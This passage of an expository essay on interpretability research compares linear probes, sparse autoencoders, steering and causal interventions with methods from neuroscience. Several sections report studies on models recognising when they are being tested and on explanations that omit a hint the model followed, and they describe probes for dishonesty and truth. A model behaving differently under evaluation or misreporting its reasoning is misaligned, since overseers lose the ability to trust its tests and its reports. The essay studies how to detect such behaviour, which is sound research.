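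The procedure is the same as for decoding gratings from V1, but failures and successes mean different things. A network's activations have no measurement noise and none of the blurring that voxels cause, so if a linear probe fails despite plenty of training data, probably no weighted sum of those activations would do well. The information may still be available at another token. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on the last token distinguished tests from ordinary use best in the middle or late layers of five models. In a sixth model, these probes were near chance in all but the first few layers, so the researchers also tried averaging the activations over all the tokens.

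When a probe can predict a concept from a neural network's activations, this is weaker evidence that the network represents the concept than a similar result would be for a brain. Activations can preserve nearly everything about the input, and when they do, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn to predict almost any property of that input.

### What a probe can memorise

A straight line can separate any three points on a sheet of paper into two groups, however we label them, unless the points lie in a row. It can't always separate four points, for example when opposite corners of a square share a label. More generally, a linear probe in d dimensions can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). A probe on Gemma's 2,560 numbers could therefore perfectly fit coin-toss labels for 2,561 sentences, and Lee had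 only 85. As with fMRI decoders, accuracy on the training data is not evidence by itself that the network represents the concept.

Testing a probe on new sentences doesn't detect every kind of memorising, because new sentences mostly contain familiar words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as singular noun. "The" is nearly always a determiner, so a probe could do well just by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag. To measure this, they created a control task in which each word was given a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only memorise each word's tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

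| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was the most accurate by a tenth of a percentage point, but it could memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because that layer made individual words easier to identify.

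Researchers still use selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a concept minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the network encodes the concept. That is too strong, because a control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed to detect. Low selectivity isn't evidence that the network lacks the concept, because a probe that reads the concept perfectly but can also memorise every random label has a selectivity of zero.

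*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Its own probe scored 74 per cent on them, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. One likely reason is that random tags are easier to learn when the network's vectors identify each word clearly. Instead of accuracy, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags therefore scores worse, even if it makes no mistakes.

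Control tasks can also target shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when transplanted into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They compared the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is also how a neuron's choice probability is calculated. At the layers they focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

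### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In June 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* at a brain-mapping conference (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis*, 2009). They had shown a dead 3.8-pound salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then tested each voxel for a difference between photographs and rest, using a threshold of one in a thousand. They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

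A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 will pass that threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. Their purpose was serious, since about a quarter of the relevant fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had reported results without such a correction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2026) collects similar results from artificial networks. Probes and several other methods produce plausible findings even in untrained networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests removes some of these findings, but not those where the random network's activations really do contain the information. For example, "terrible" and "wonderful" have different input vectors, and random layers transform these vectors without making them the same. A probe trained on enough film reviews can therefore separate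 positive reviews from negative ones, much as a flexible decoder could detect faces from a recording of the retina.

The remedy in the paper is to compare the trained network with B random versions of it, fitting a new probe to each:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers applied this test to the language model BERT. Probes on every layer classified film reviews as positive or negative clearly better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. In identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions.

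In a third experiment, the researchers used a small model, Pythia-160M, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained vectors for the names and randomised only the layers above. The vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better. The trained layers therefore improved the prediction, but comparing them with guessing would have overstated their contribution, because much of the information was already in the vectors.

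A network that fails this test may still contain the information, but the probe's success is no evidence that the network learned to compute it. Even that conclusion is tentative for the film reviews, because the experiment used only 1,000 sentences and BERT's later layers were beginning to outperform the random ones. Neuroscientists can't run a comparison like this, because it would require a brain with normal anatomy and random connections.

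Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts across versions of two larger Pythia models saved during training. They measured each concept's selectivity and how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the concept's directions. Sensitivity reached its first peak before selectivity rose most steeply for 11 concepts in one model and 9 in the other. For several concepts, sensitivity then fell while the probe's score stayed high, so a probe can detect a concept just as well after training has largely stopped acting on it.

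### When a probe measures two things at once

A trained network can pass all these checks and the probe may still track the wrong property, like the cell that responds to redness and seems to detect ripeness. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains why accuracy can't reveal this. Suppose a probe should detect whether a restaurant review praises the service, T, but food quality, N, tends to go with it. Both are 1 for good and 0 for bad. One probe scores reviews as T and another as T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to every review with good service and 0 or 0.5 to those with bad service, so both probes have a perfect AUROC. But only the second changes its score when the food gets worse.

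Klein tested this in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four pairs of properties. Each pair had a target, which the probe should detect, and a nuisance, a correlated property it should ignore. The two matched in 90 per cent of the training examples. For each pair, Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes using different layers and methods, then edited texts to change only the nuisance, such as by swapping the gender in a surgeon's biography. Two other language models screened the edits. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, changed the probes' scores very little.

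The table shows how far a nuisance edit shifts Qwen's score, divided by the gap between the two target classes. A ratio of 1 would mean that changing the food moved the "service" score as much as changing the service.

| Target and nuisance | Range among equally accurate probes | Probe with the best AUROC | Probe chosen on conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
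| Surgeon or nurse, and gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Negative review and use of "I" or "we" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Negative review and words like "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

For the last column, Klein chose the probe that did best on examples where the target and nuisance disagreed, such as biographies of female surgeons. These examples serve the same purpose as the ripe green apples. The candidates included probes fitted after removing the directions along which the nuisance varied. Choosing probes this way lowered average AUROC by at most 0.007, a loss well worth accepting.

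The problem came mainly from the training examples. Negative reviews are generally no more likely than positive ones to use "I", but a probe learned to rely on the word when it was trained on a sample in which they were. Balancing the training examples removed most of the effect in three of the four settings. Some of it remained for food and service, partly because their directions in the model's activations overlap. A probe may therefore mix two concepts that the model represents separately, so its errors are not good evidence that the model mixes them too.

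Two further language models judged that 12 to 22 per cent of Klein's accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or broken the text. Each test also covers only a nuisance that someone thought to check for.

### How much depends on the prompt

Researchers also want a probe to work on inputs unlike those used to build it. Some have tried to measure whether language models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability that would make safety tests less trustworthy. They take the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and check how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Two studies used this method to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and they reached opposite conclusions.

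Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary use, and tested all 36 pairs with the same tasks. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With the same announcement, changing only the description of ordinary use could move the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. Both published correlations lie within the range of the 36 pairs. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the sign also varied with the wording in two other model families.

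The directions depended on the wording of the prompts. Two directions that Noël built from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Directions built from different pairs of prompts had an average cosine of 0.37. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the directions from different prompts had something in common, but most of each direction was specific to the wording.

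Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores came from differences between the models. Adding more test questions would hardly help, because different prompts rank the models differently. Unlimited questions would raise reliability from 0.018 to 0.021, and unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.54, but researchers usually want 0.8. Noël estimates that a fair comparison needs about nine prompts even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

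The test examples had another flaw. The "evaluation" examples were artificial multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built meaningless directions by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the evaluation, and these scored 70 to 116 per cent as high as the published ones. This is partly because the published score is the best from any layer, and with dozens of layers a meaningless direction will do fairly well on one of them.

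A score from a single prompt is a poor basis for comparing models, but models may still be able to recognise tests. One of the two scaling results held up after a correction for choosing the best layer, with its correlation falling only from 0.60 to 0.56.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that someone has already labelled. Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, look for directions without labels. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, f, and then reconstructs the vector from that list:

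f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Cf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts A, a, C and c so that ĥ is close to h while most entries of f are zero. Lee used an SAE that turned Gemma's 2,560 numbers into 16,384, of which about 11 were active for each prompt. Researchers call the entries of f features or latents, and "latents" avoids confusion with features of a stimulus. They hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, even though the network's own units usually respond to several.

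To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the texts that activate it most. Hubel and Wiesel's successors described neurons in the same way, and the method has the same weakness here. One of Lee's latents was active for only three prompts, all of them paradoxes, which made up 9 per cent of the paradoxes tested. Lee calls it only a candidate paradox detector.

If sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents correspond to concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and generalise better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task they fitted a probe to the latents that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They then chose the best probing method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once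 without. The SAE probe was chosen in 14 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered average test performance. It brought no overall gain when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, ordinary probes usually did better.

Nobody knows which concepts a real language model uses, so an SAE might score lower than an ordinary probe because the labels match the model's concepts poorly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Ordinary probes detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes have the advantage of training on labels, but the gap suggests that current SAEs recover the true features imperfectly.

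Other studies have found SAE probes helpful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that studies use different tokens, classifiers and baselines, so the findings need not conflict. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, SAE probes seemed to have an advantage when they could use every token in a text, but much of that advantage disappeared when ordinary probes could do so too.

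Sparse autoencoders remain useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, and for seeing what a probe relies on. In a task about mentions of living rooms, one of the eight latents in a probe responded to living rooms and another to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe's AUROC on altered texts by 0.024.

### Why simple probes often work

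Probes need very little compute. Noël's main results, with 36 directions for each of ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Probes can also work with few examples of what they should detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty with between one and ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples. Spam is easy to detect, as they acknowledge, and a model's rarer kinds of misbehaviour may be harder.

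Theory also gives a reason to expect linear probes to work. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that important parts of a transformer read activation vectors only through weighted sums. A part of this kind that detects the concept of France applies the same weights whether the text names France or describes the country of the Eiffel Tower, so the information has to lie along the same directions in both cases. They found signs of this in Llama 3 8B, using countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. In 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, the vector for a category's name was more similar to the vectors for indirect descriptions of that category than to those for descriptions of other categories.

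They also trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, but replaced its usual linear output with a nonlinear one. In some runs the network got about 95 per cent of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 per cent. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that the network could use but the linear probe couldn't.

This argument is better than the similar one about neurons adding up their inputs, because researchers know exactly what computations a transformer performs. But the theorem starts from concepts that a weighted sum can recover, so it doesn't show that a weighted sum can recover all of a network's concepts. Standard transformers also contain nonlinear parts, which could use information that a linear probe would miss.

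### Judging a claim about an internal concept

The checks below apply to any claim that a probe has found a concept in a model. The second column applies them to Lee's probe for coherence.

| Check | Lee's probe |
|---|---|
| Did the probe work on new cases, and not just new wordings of the training cases? | Yes. Lee held out whole families of sentences. |
| Could the probe have memorised the answers, or could the best layer have won by luck? | Probably not. The result stayed significant (p = 0.018) after shuffling labels within families and correcting for 35 depths. |
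| Does it beat classifiers that see only the text? | Yes, by 0.79 to 0.54. |
| Does it beat the same probe on an untrained network? | Lee compared it only with text classifiers and shuffled labels. |
| Do the examples separate the concept from its likely confounds? | No. Every coherent sentence was written as a control, so the probe might detect something else about the controls. |
| Does the result hold for other prompts and models? | Unknown. Lee used one prompt template and one model. |
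| Is the label the only reasonable description of what the probe detects? | No. A general sense that something is odd would also fit, and the model itself called 58 of the 85 sentences paradoxes. |
| Does the model use the information? | Unknown. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a statistically significant direction left one model's behaviour unchanged. |

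## Testing whether a network uses the concept a probe finds

Lee's probe could distinguish coherent sentences from incoherent ones, but that doesn't show that Gemma's answers depend on this information. Klein edited only the texts, which shows what a probe's score responds to but not whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the network's activations and see whether its output changes, much as neuroscientists stimulate or silence part of a brain. They can make the change exactly in an artificial network, but the result is still easy to misread.

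### A network with two units

Suppose a network has two internal units, a and b, and both always equal a feature s. The feature is 1 when a picture shows a face and −1 when it doesn't. The network answers "face" if b is above zero and "no face" if b is below zero. Its answer doesn't depend on unit a.

A probe on either unit will be perfect. Setting a to zero changes nothing, and setting b to zero destroys the behaviour, so these interventions give the right result. But researchers rarely know which units to test, and they usually remove the direction that the probe has found. If h is the activation vector and v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

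h − (h·v)v

Here h is (s, s). A probe that weights both units equally has the direction (1, 1), which scaled to unit length is v = (1/√2, 1/√2). Then h·v is √2 · s, and subtracting (√2 · s)v from h leaves (0, 0). The behaviour disappears, so the network seems to use everything along the probe's direction, including a.

Other probes lead to other conclusions, although all of them are perfectly accurate:

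| Probe's weights on a and b | Value of b after removing the direction | Network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | s | Unchanged |
| 2, 1 | 0.4s | Unchanged |
| 1, 1 | 0 | Destroyed |
| 0, 1 | 0 | Destroyed |

Someone whose probe relied mainly on a might conclude that the network doesn't use s, which is also wrong. Crediting a is the more likely mistake, because most training methods penalise large weights and would produce equal ones here.

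Information can even reach a network's final scores without affecting its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a label Z is either 0 or 1, and the network gives one answer a score of 0 and the other a score of Z − 2. Z can be recovered exactly from the second score, but that score is always −2 or −1, so the network always chooses the answer that scores 0.

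### Removing, steering and swapping

Removing a direction may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere, as in the top row of the table. Removing it may also have an effect even if the network doesn't use the concept, since any large enough change can disrupt a network. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of removing random directions, preferably ones that take away as much of the activation as the probe's direction does.

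Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αv. If v stands for "face", adding it should produce more "face" answers and subtracting it should produce fewer, which is more specific than predicting that the network's behaviour will be disrupted. The effect depends on the size of α. In the two-unit network, subtracting v once from the activations (1, 1) leaves b at about 0.29, so the answer stays the same. Changing the answer requires subtracting more than √2 (about 1.41) times v.

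If steering a network with small doses has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe recovered a true-or-false fact perfectly, but steering with doses of up to 8.6 per cent of the activations' typical size had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. Very large doses can push a model directly towards one answer letter, according to *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026). If the experimenters have varied which option each letter stands for, these pushes cancel out and steering appears to have no effect.

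Steering may fail even at a well-chosen strength. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested Gemma for the realization effect, people's tendency to take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. A linear readout succeeded but steering did not. This result may be specific to that model or to tasks with numerical answers. It helps to decide beforehand what would count as a failed experiment. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a steering method failed a preliminary check of the experimental setup, so the researchers drew no conclusion in either direction.

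In an interchange intervention, researchers don't have to choose how much to change the network's activity. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the two-unit network, they could copy values from a run on a picture without a face into a run on a picture with one. Copying a would leave the answer unchanged, while copying b would change it to "no face". The network produces each copied value in ordinary use, though the combination may be new. But copying the component along the direction (1, 1) would also change the answer, so researchers could wrongly conclude that the network uses a too unless they test a and b separately.

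All of these tests need a control for effects unrelated to the concept. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 per cent of explanations gave the expert's view as a reason.

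Eftekharizadeh tested whether models that had been given a hint naming an answer used it internally when explaining themselves, even if they didn't mention it. In one model, a fitted direction recovered which answer the hint named with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a matched random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with which answer the hint named, and the comparison with random directions had not revealed this. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use is "not established", because the hint might act through a pathway the experiment didn't test.

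### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a network needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, but it doesn't obviously need the depth, which is the number of unclosed brackets. The basic networks had two layers with one attention head each, and were right 98.2 to 100 per cent of the time when the matching brackets were at least ten positions apart.

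On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, but removing the probe's directions did not reduce the network's accuracy. Removing small sets of directions that carried the distance between brackets also had almost no effect, whereas removing the same number of random directions substantially harmed performance. Blocking the second layer's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.

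They then copied activations from a normal run into a run with a corrupted input. Activations copied from just before the second layer's attention restored none of the correct answers, while those copied from just after it restored all of them. The network therefore finds the matching bracket in the second layer's attention.

It is less clear that the network ignores depth and distance. Blocking attention to a bracket is much harsher than removing an estimate of depth, because it removes everything the network could learn from that bracket, including its type. The team also intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, and found that the depth and distance directions contributed to them. The network probably uses this information to find the bracket. Removing the probe's directions from the activations would not have shown this on its own, because the network can still answer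 correctly without them.

The team found a similar pattern when a network of the same design had to make a verb agree with its subject despite other nouns in between. Blocking the connection from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. Both tasks depend on retrieving one earlier item, so they may favour this kind of result.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe direction for truth that influences a model's answers and asked which parts of the direction were responsible. This is the problem of the direction (1, 1) in a real model. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements, and used a sparse autoencoder to express its activations in terms of 16,384 latents.

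The researchers ranked the latents by how closely their directions lined up with the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "true" over "false". The top 200 in each ranking had only 22 latents in common, though chance alone would give about 2.4. They then removed the contributions of different groups of latents and counted how many answers changed.

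| Latents removed | Answers changed, main test (16 latents) | Answers changed, statements not used for ranking (28 latents) |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% | 12% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1% |

The model still always answered "true" or "false", so a general breakdown did not cause the changes. Removing the latents that ranked highly only for the probe affected the answers less but shifted the probe's score more, by 24 per cent compared with 5 per cent. A researcher who judged interventions by the probe's score would therefore have chosen the wrong latents.

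Part of this result comes from the method, because the researchers chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the output. The gap was narrower on statements not used in the ranking. Latents that mattered only to the probe still changed far more answers than random ones, so unlike *a*, they do affect the output. Some may have been inactive most of the time. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by activity as well as direction, removing them changed 17.6 per cent of answers, against 6.1 per cent for the 16 that lined up best with the probe.

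In a test with 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The removal took away some of the model's evidence for "true", whether or not the statement was true, so the latents did not control whether the model answered honestly either.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Across four concepts, removing features that contributed only to a probe never changed the model's most likely next word, while removing features that contributed only to the output always changed it and barely changed the probe's score. The output-only groups were usually larger, about twice the size on average, so the contrast is slightly less clear than it looks.

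### Cases where the network does use the concept

Information that a probe can decode often affects a network's output. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. Yetman (2025) recounts in *Representation in large language models* that, at best, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When a quarter of the possible games were left out of its training data, 99.98 per cent of its moves were still legal across the full range of games, so it can't have been relying on memorised sequences. Probes can recover the position of the pieces from its activations, and editing that position in the activations changes which moves it predicts.

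*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes similar evidence for grammar. Changing how BERT encodes the boundaries of relative clauses affected its choice between singular and plural verbs as English grammar predicts. For logic, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that single directions can control models' judgements of whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is plausible. Plausibility affected the validity judgements of all ten models tested when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, so a direction that controls these judgements may encode a mixture of validity and plausibility.

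Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text, including Chameleon-7B. They removed the direction that separates Chameleon-7B's average text token from its average image token while the model answered questions in text alone. At the sixth layer, this lowered accuracy at following directions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions matched the effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a related model trained only on text, lowered accuracy at following directions by only 2 points.

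The intervention also affected mental rotation tasks. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't show that Chameleon forms anything like an image. The direction might carry a description, learned from images, of where things are. Anderson's problem about the format of mental images therefore arises even when all of a system's activations are available.

In BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, some spatial information is used and some is only decodable. Probes found spatial information in the part of its activations linked to interpreting images, but removing directions there did not selectively impair spatial tasks. Removing a single direction linked to generating images did, a difference that could not have been predicted from the probe scores alone.

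### Matching a network to an algorithm

A successful intervention shows that some state affects the output, but researchers often want to know what algorithm the network is carrying out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a condition for this. Their example is a task with two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

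1. Set B₁ to 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the faces match and 0 if they don't.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

Suppose some part of a network's activations seems to encode B₂. A researcher gives the network two squares and two smiling faces, and it answers "yes". The researcher then copies in the state for B₂ from a run with one smile and one frown. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "no", even though its input still shows two smiles. If the input has a square and a circle instead of two squares, the same swap should change the answer from "no" to "yes". General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce both changes.

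An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if every intervention under consideration works out in this way. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions. For each intervention i,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. In an earlier experiment with a trained network, no set of units corresponded to B₁ or B₂, but researchers found a match after they rotated the space of activations. Each variable was a direction in that space, spread across many units.

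Deciding which translations to allow is difficult. A circuit could work out whether the shapes match and, separately, compute the final answer from all four items at once, without ever comparing the faces on their own. Whether the faces match can still be deduced from the final answer and whether the shapes match, so a translation can extract B₂ from those two states. The three-step algorithm then counts as an abstraction of this circuit too. But to "set" B₁ here, an experimenter has to rewrite how the circuit computes its answer, not just change a number.

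Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the translation can be any one-to-one function, however convoluted, then nearly any network that solves a task implements nearly any algorithm for it, provided the network is large enough and preserves most distinctions from layer to layer. Anderson's recoding let a rival theorist match behaviour, and these translations also match the results of interventions. According to Geiger and colleagues, Sutter's team had great difficulty finding such translations in practice, even knowing that they exist.

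One proposal is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. This fits the idea that later parts of a network can easily use information that lies along a direction. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map captures, and nobody has shown that a brain or a large model encodes all its variables linearly.

Another restriction is that the translation must also work on inputs that weren't used to find it. If B₂ carries a judgement of sameness, the translation should work for two arrows as well as two faces. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on altered tasks, such as checking whether a price lies within a range when the currency changes. Testing on new inputs seems better than requiring linearity, because a translation can fail the test, whereas linearity is an assumption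 about how the network stores information. For a fixed list of inputs, Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even a convoluted translation, since someone can still use it to control the network.

Researchers also need to say beforehand which physical change counts as which intervention. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) imagine someone who claims that A causes B, and so predicts that intervening on B will not change A. Whenever an experiment does change A, this person replies that the experimenter must have intervened on A as well, so no result can refute the claim. A researcher who keeps adjusting the translation until the swaps succeed is in much the same position.

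### When a cause is also a representation

Krakauer and Ramsey could accept all these results and still call the states causal mediators rather than representations. Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria for representation, and Geiger and colleagues adopt them. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes provide evidence about the first criterion, and interventions provide evidence about the second.

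As with stimulation of MT, interventions on a network can produce candidate misrepresentations. If a researcher sets B₂ to 0 when the input contains two smiles, B₂ is wrong about the faces and the network gives the wrong answer. Errors that arise without intervention would be more convincing evidence of misrepresentation. Suppose a truth probe labels a false statement as true. If the model also answers "true", and correcting its state corrects the answer, then the state was probably in error. If the model answers correctly despite the probe's label, the probe is more likely to be wrong.

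Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion and counts a state as representing a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism. Yetman points out that accuracy doesn't guarantee success. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. These examples show that a map doesn't explain success by itself. But Harding's criterion requires only that a representation can be wrong, and neither example shows that something that can't be wrong could still be a map.

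Yetman's objection to tying representation to a single task is stronger. A representation should help with many tasks, as a map helps with many journeys, and a state that affects answers on only one benchmark may be just a trick for that benchmark.

Causal role also leaves open where a network's content comes from. It can't come from natural selection, because language models did not evolve. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, compare them to Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person, assembled from a swamp by lightning. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history. Shea answers that its states would have no settled content at first but could acquire some as it learned from feedback. Training gives a neural network this kind of history by changing its weights in ways that reduce errors. An untrained network that happened to have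 Othello-GPT's weights would lack that history.

If a network's states get their functions from training, then training also constrains what they represent. Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move in a list, so its states could represent the board or only patterns in such lists. Millikan's approach favours the board, because it is very hard to specify the patterns without mentioning it. For a model trained on text about everything, the simplest explanation of its success is much harder to identify.

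Philosophers disagree about how far such arguments go. As Sprevak and Fallon report, Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that language models have content that doesn't depend on human interpreters, and that they don't need bodies or senses to have it. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers have a fundamentally different concept of representation from cognitive scientists, with different assumptions about content, error and use. Both could be right, since engineers may call any useful internal encoding a representation, and some of those encodings may also meet the stricter standard.

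Showing that a model has beliefs would take still more evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that internal methods are too fragile to show that a model has beliefs or intentions unless researchers also test its behaviour severely in many settings. This seems right for the truth probe, because removing latents that bias Gemma towards "true" shows only how it answers one kind of question, whereas a belief should also affect what it says and does elsewhere.

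### What carries over to brains

Neuroscientists can apply several of these lessons with existing tools, including one about compensation, which made the LIP experiments hard to interpret. Networks also seem to compensate, even within a single run. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers altered a model's running estimate of the hidden process behind a sequence. When they altered it after about the first third of the layers, the change usually carried through to the model's predictions, as measured by further probes. When they altered it earlier, later layers seemed to erase the predictions implied by the new estimate and restore the original ones. If an intervention has no effect, the network may therefore have undone it before it reached the output.

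A unit's selectivity for a concept does not show that the network needs that unit. *Much Easier Said than Done* reports that removing the units that linear probes identify as highly selective does little or no damage to a network. A neuron that responds only to faces may likewise contribute little to recognising them. An intervention is more informative when researchers predict the particular change it will cause, as Salzman's team did in MT. Researchers who stimulate chosen cells could also use Eftekharizadeh's control and select a comparison group of cells by running the same analysis with scrambled labels.

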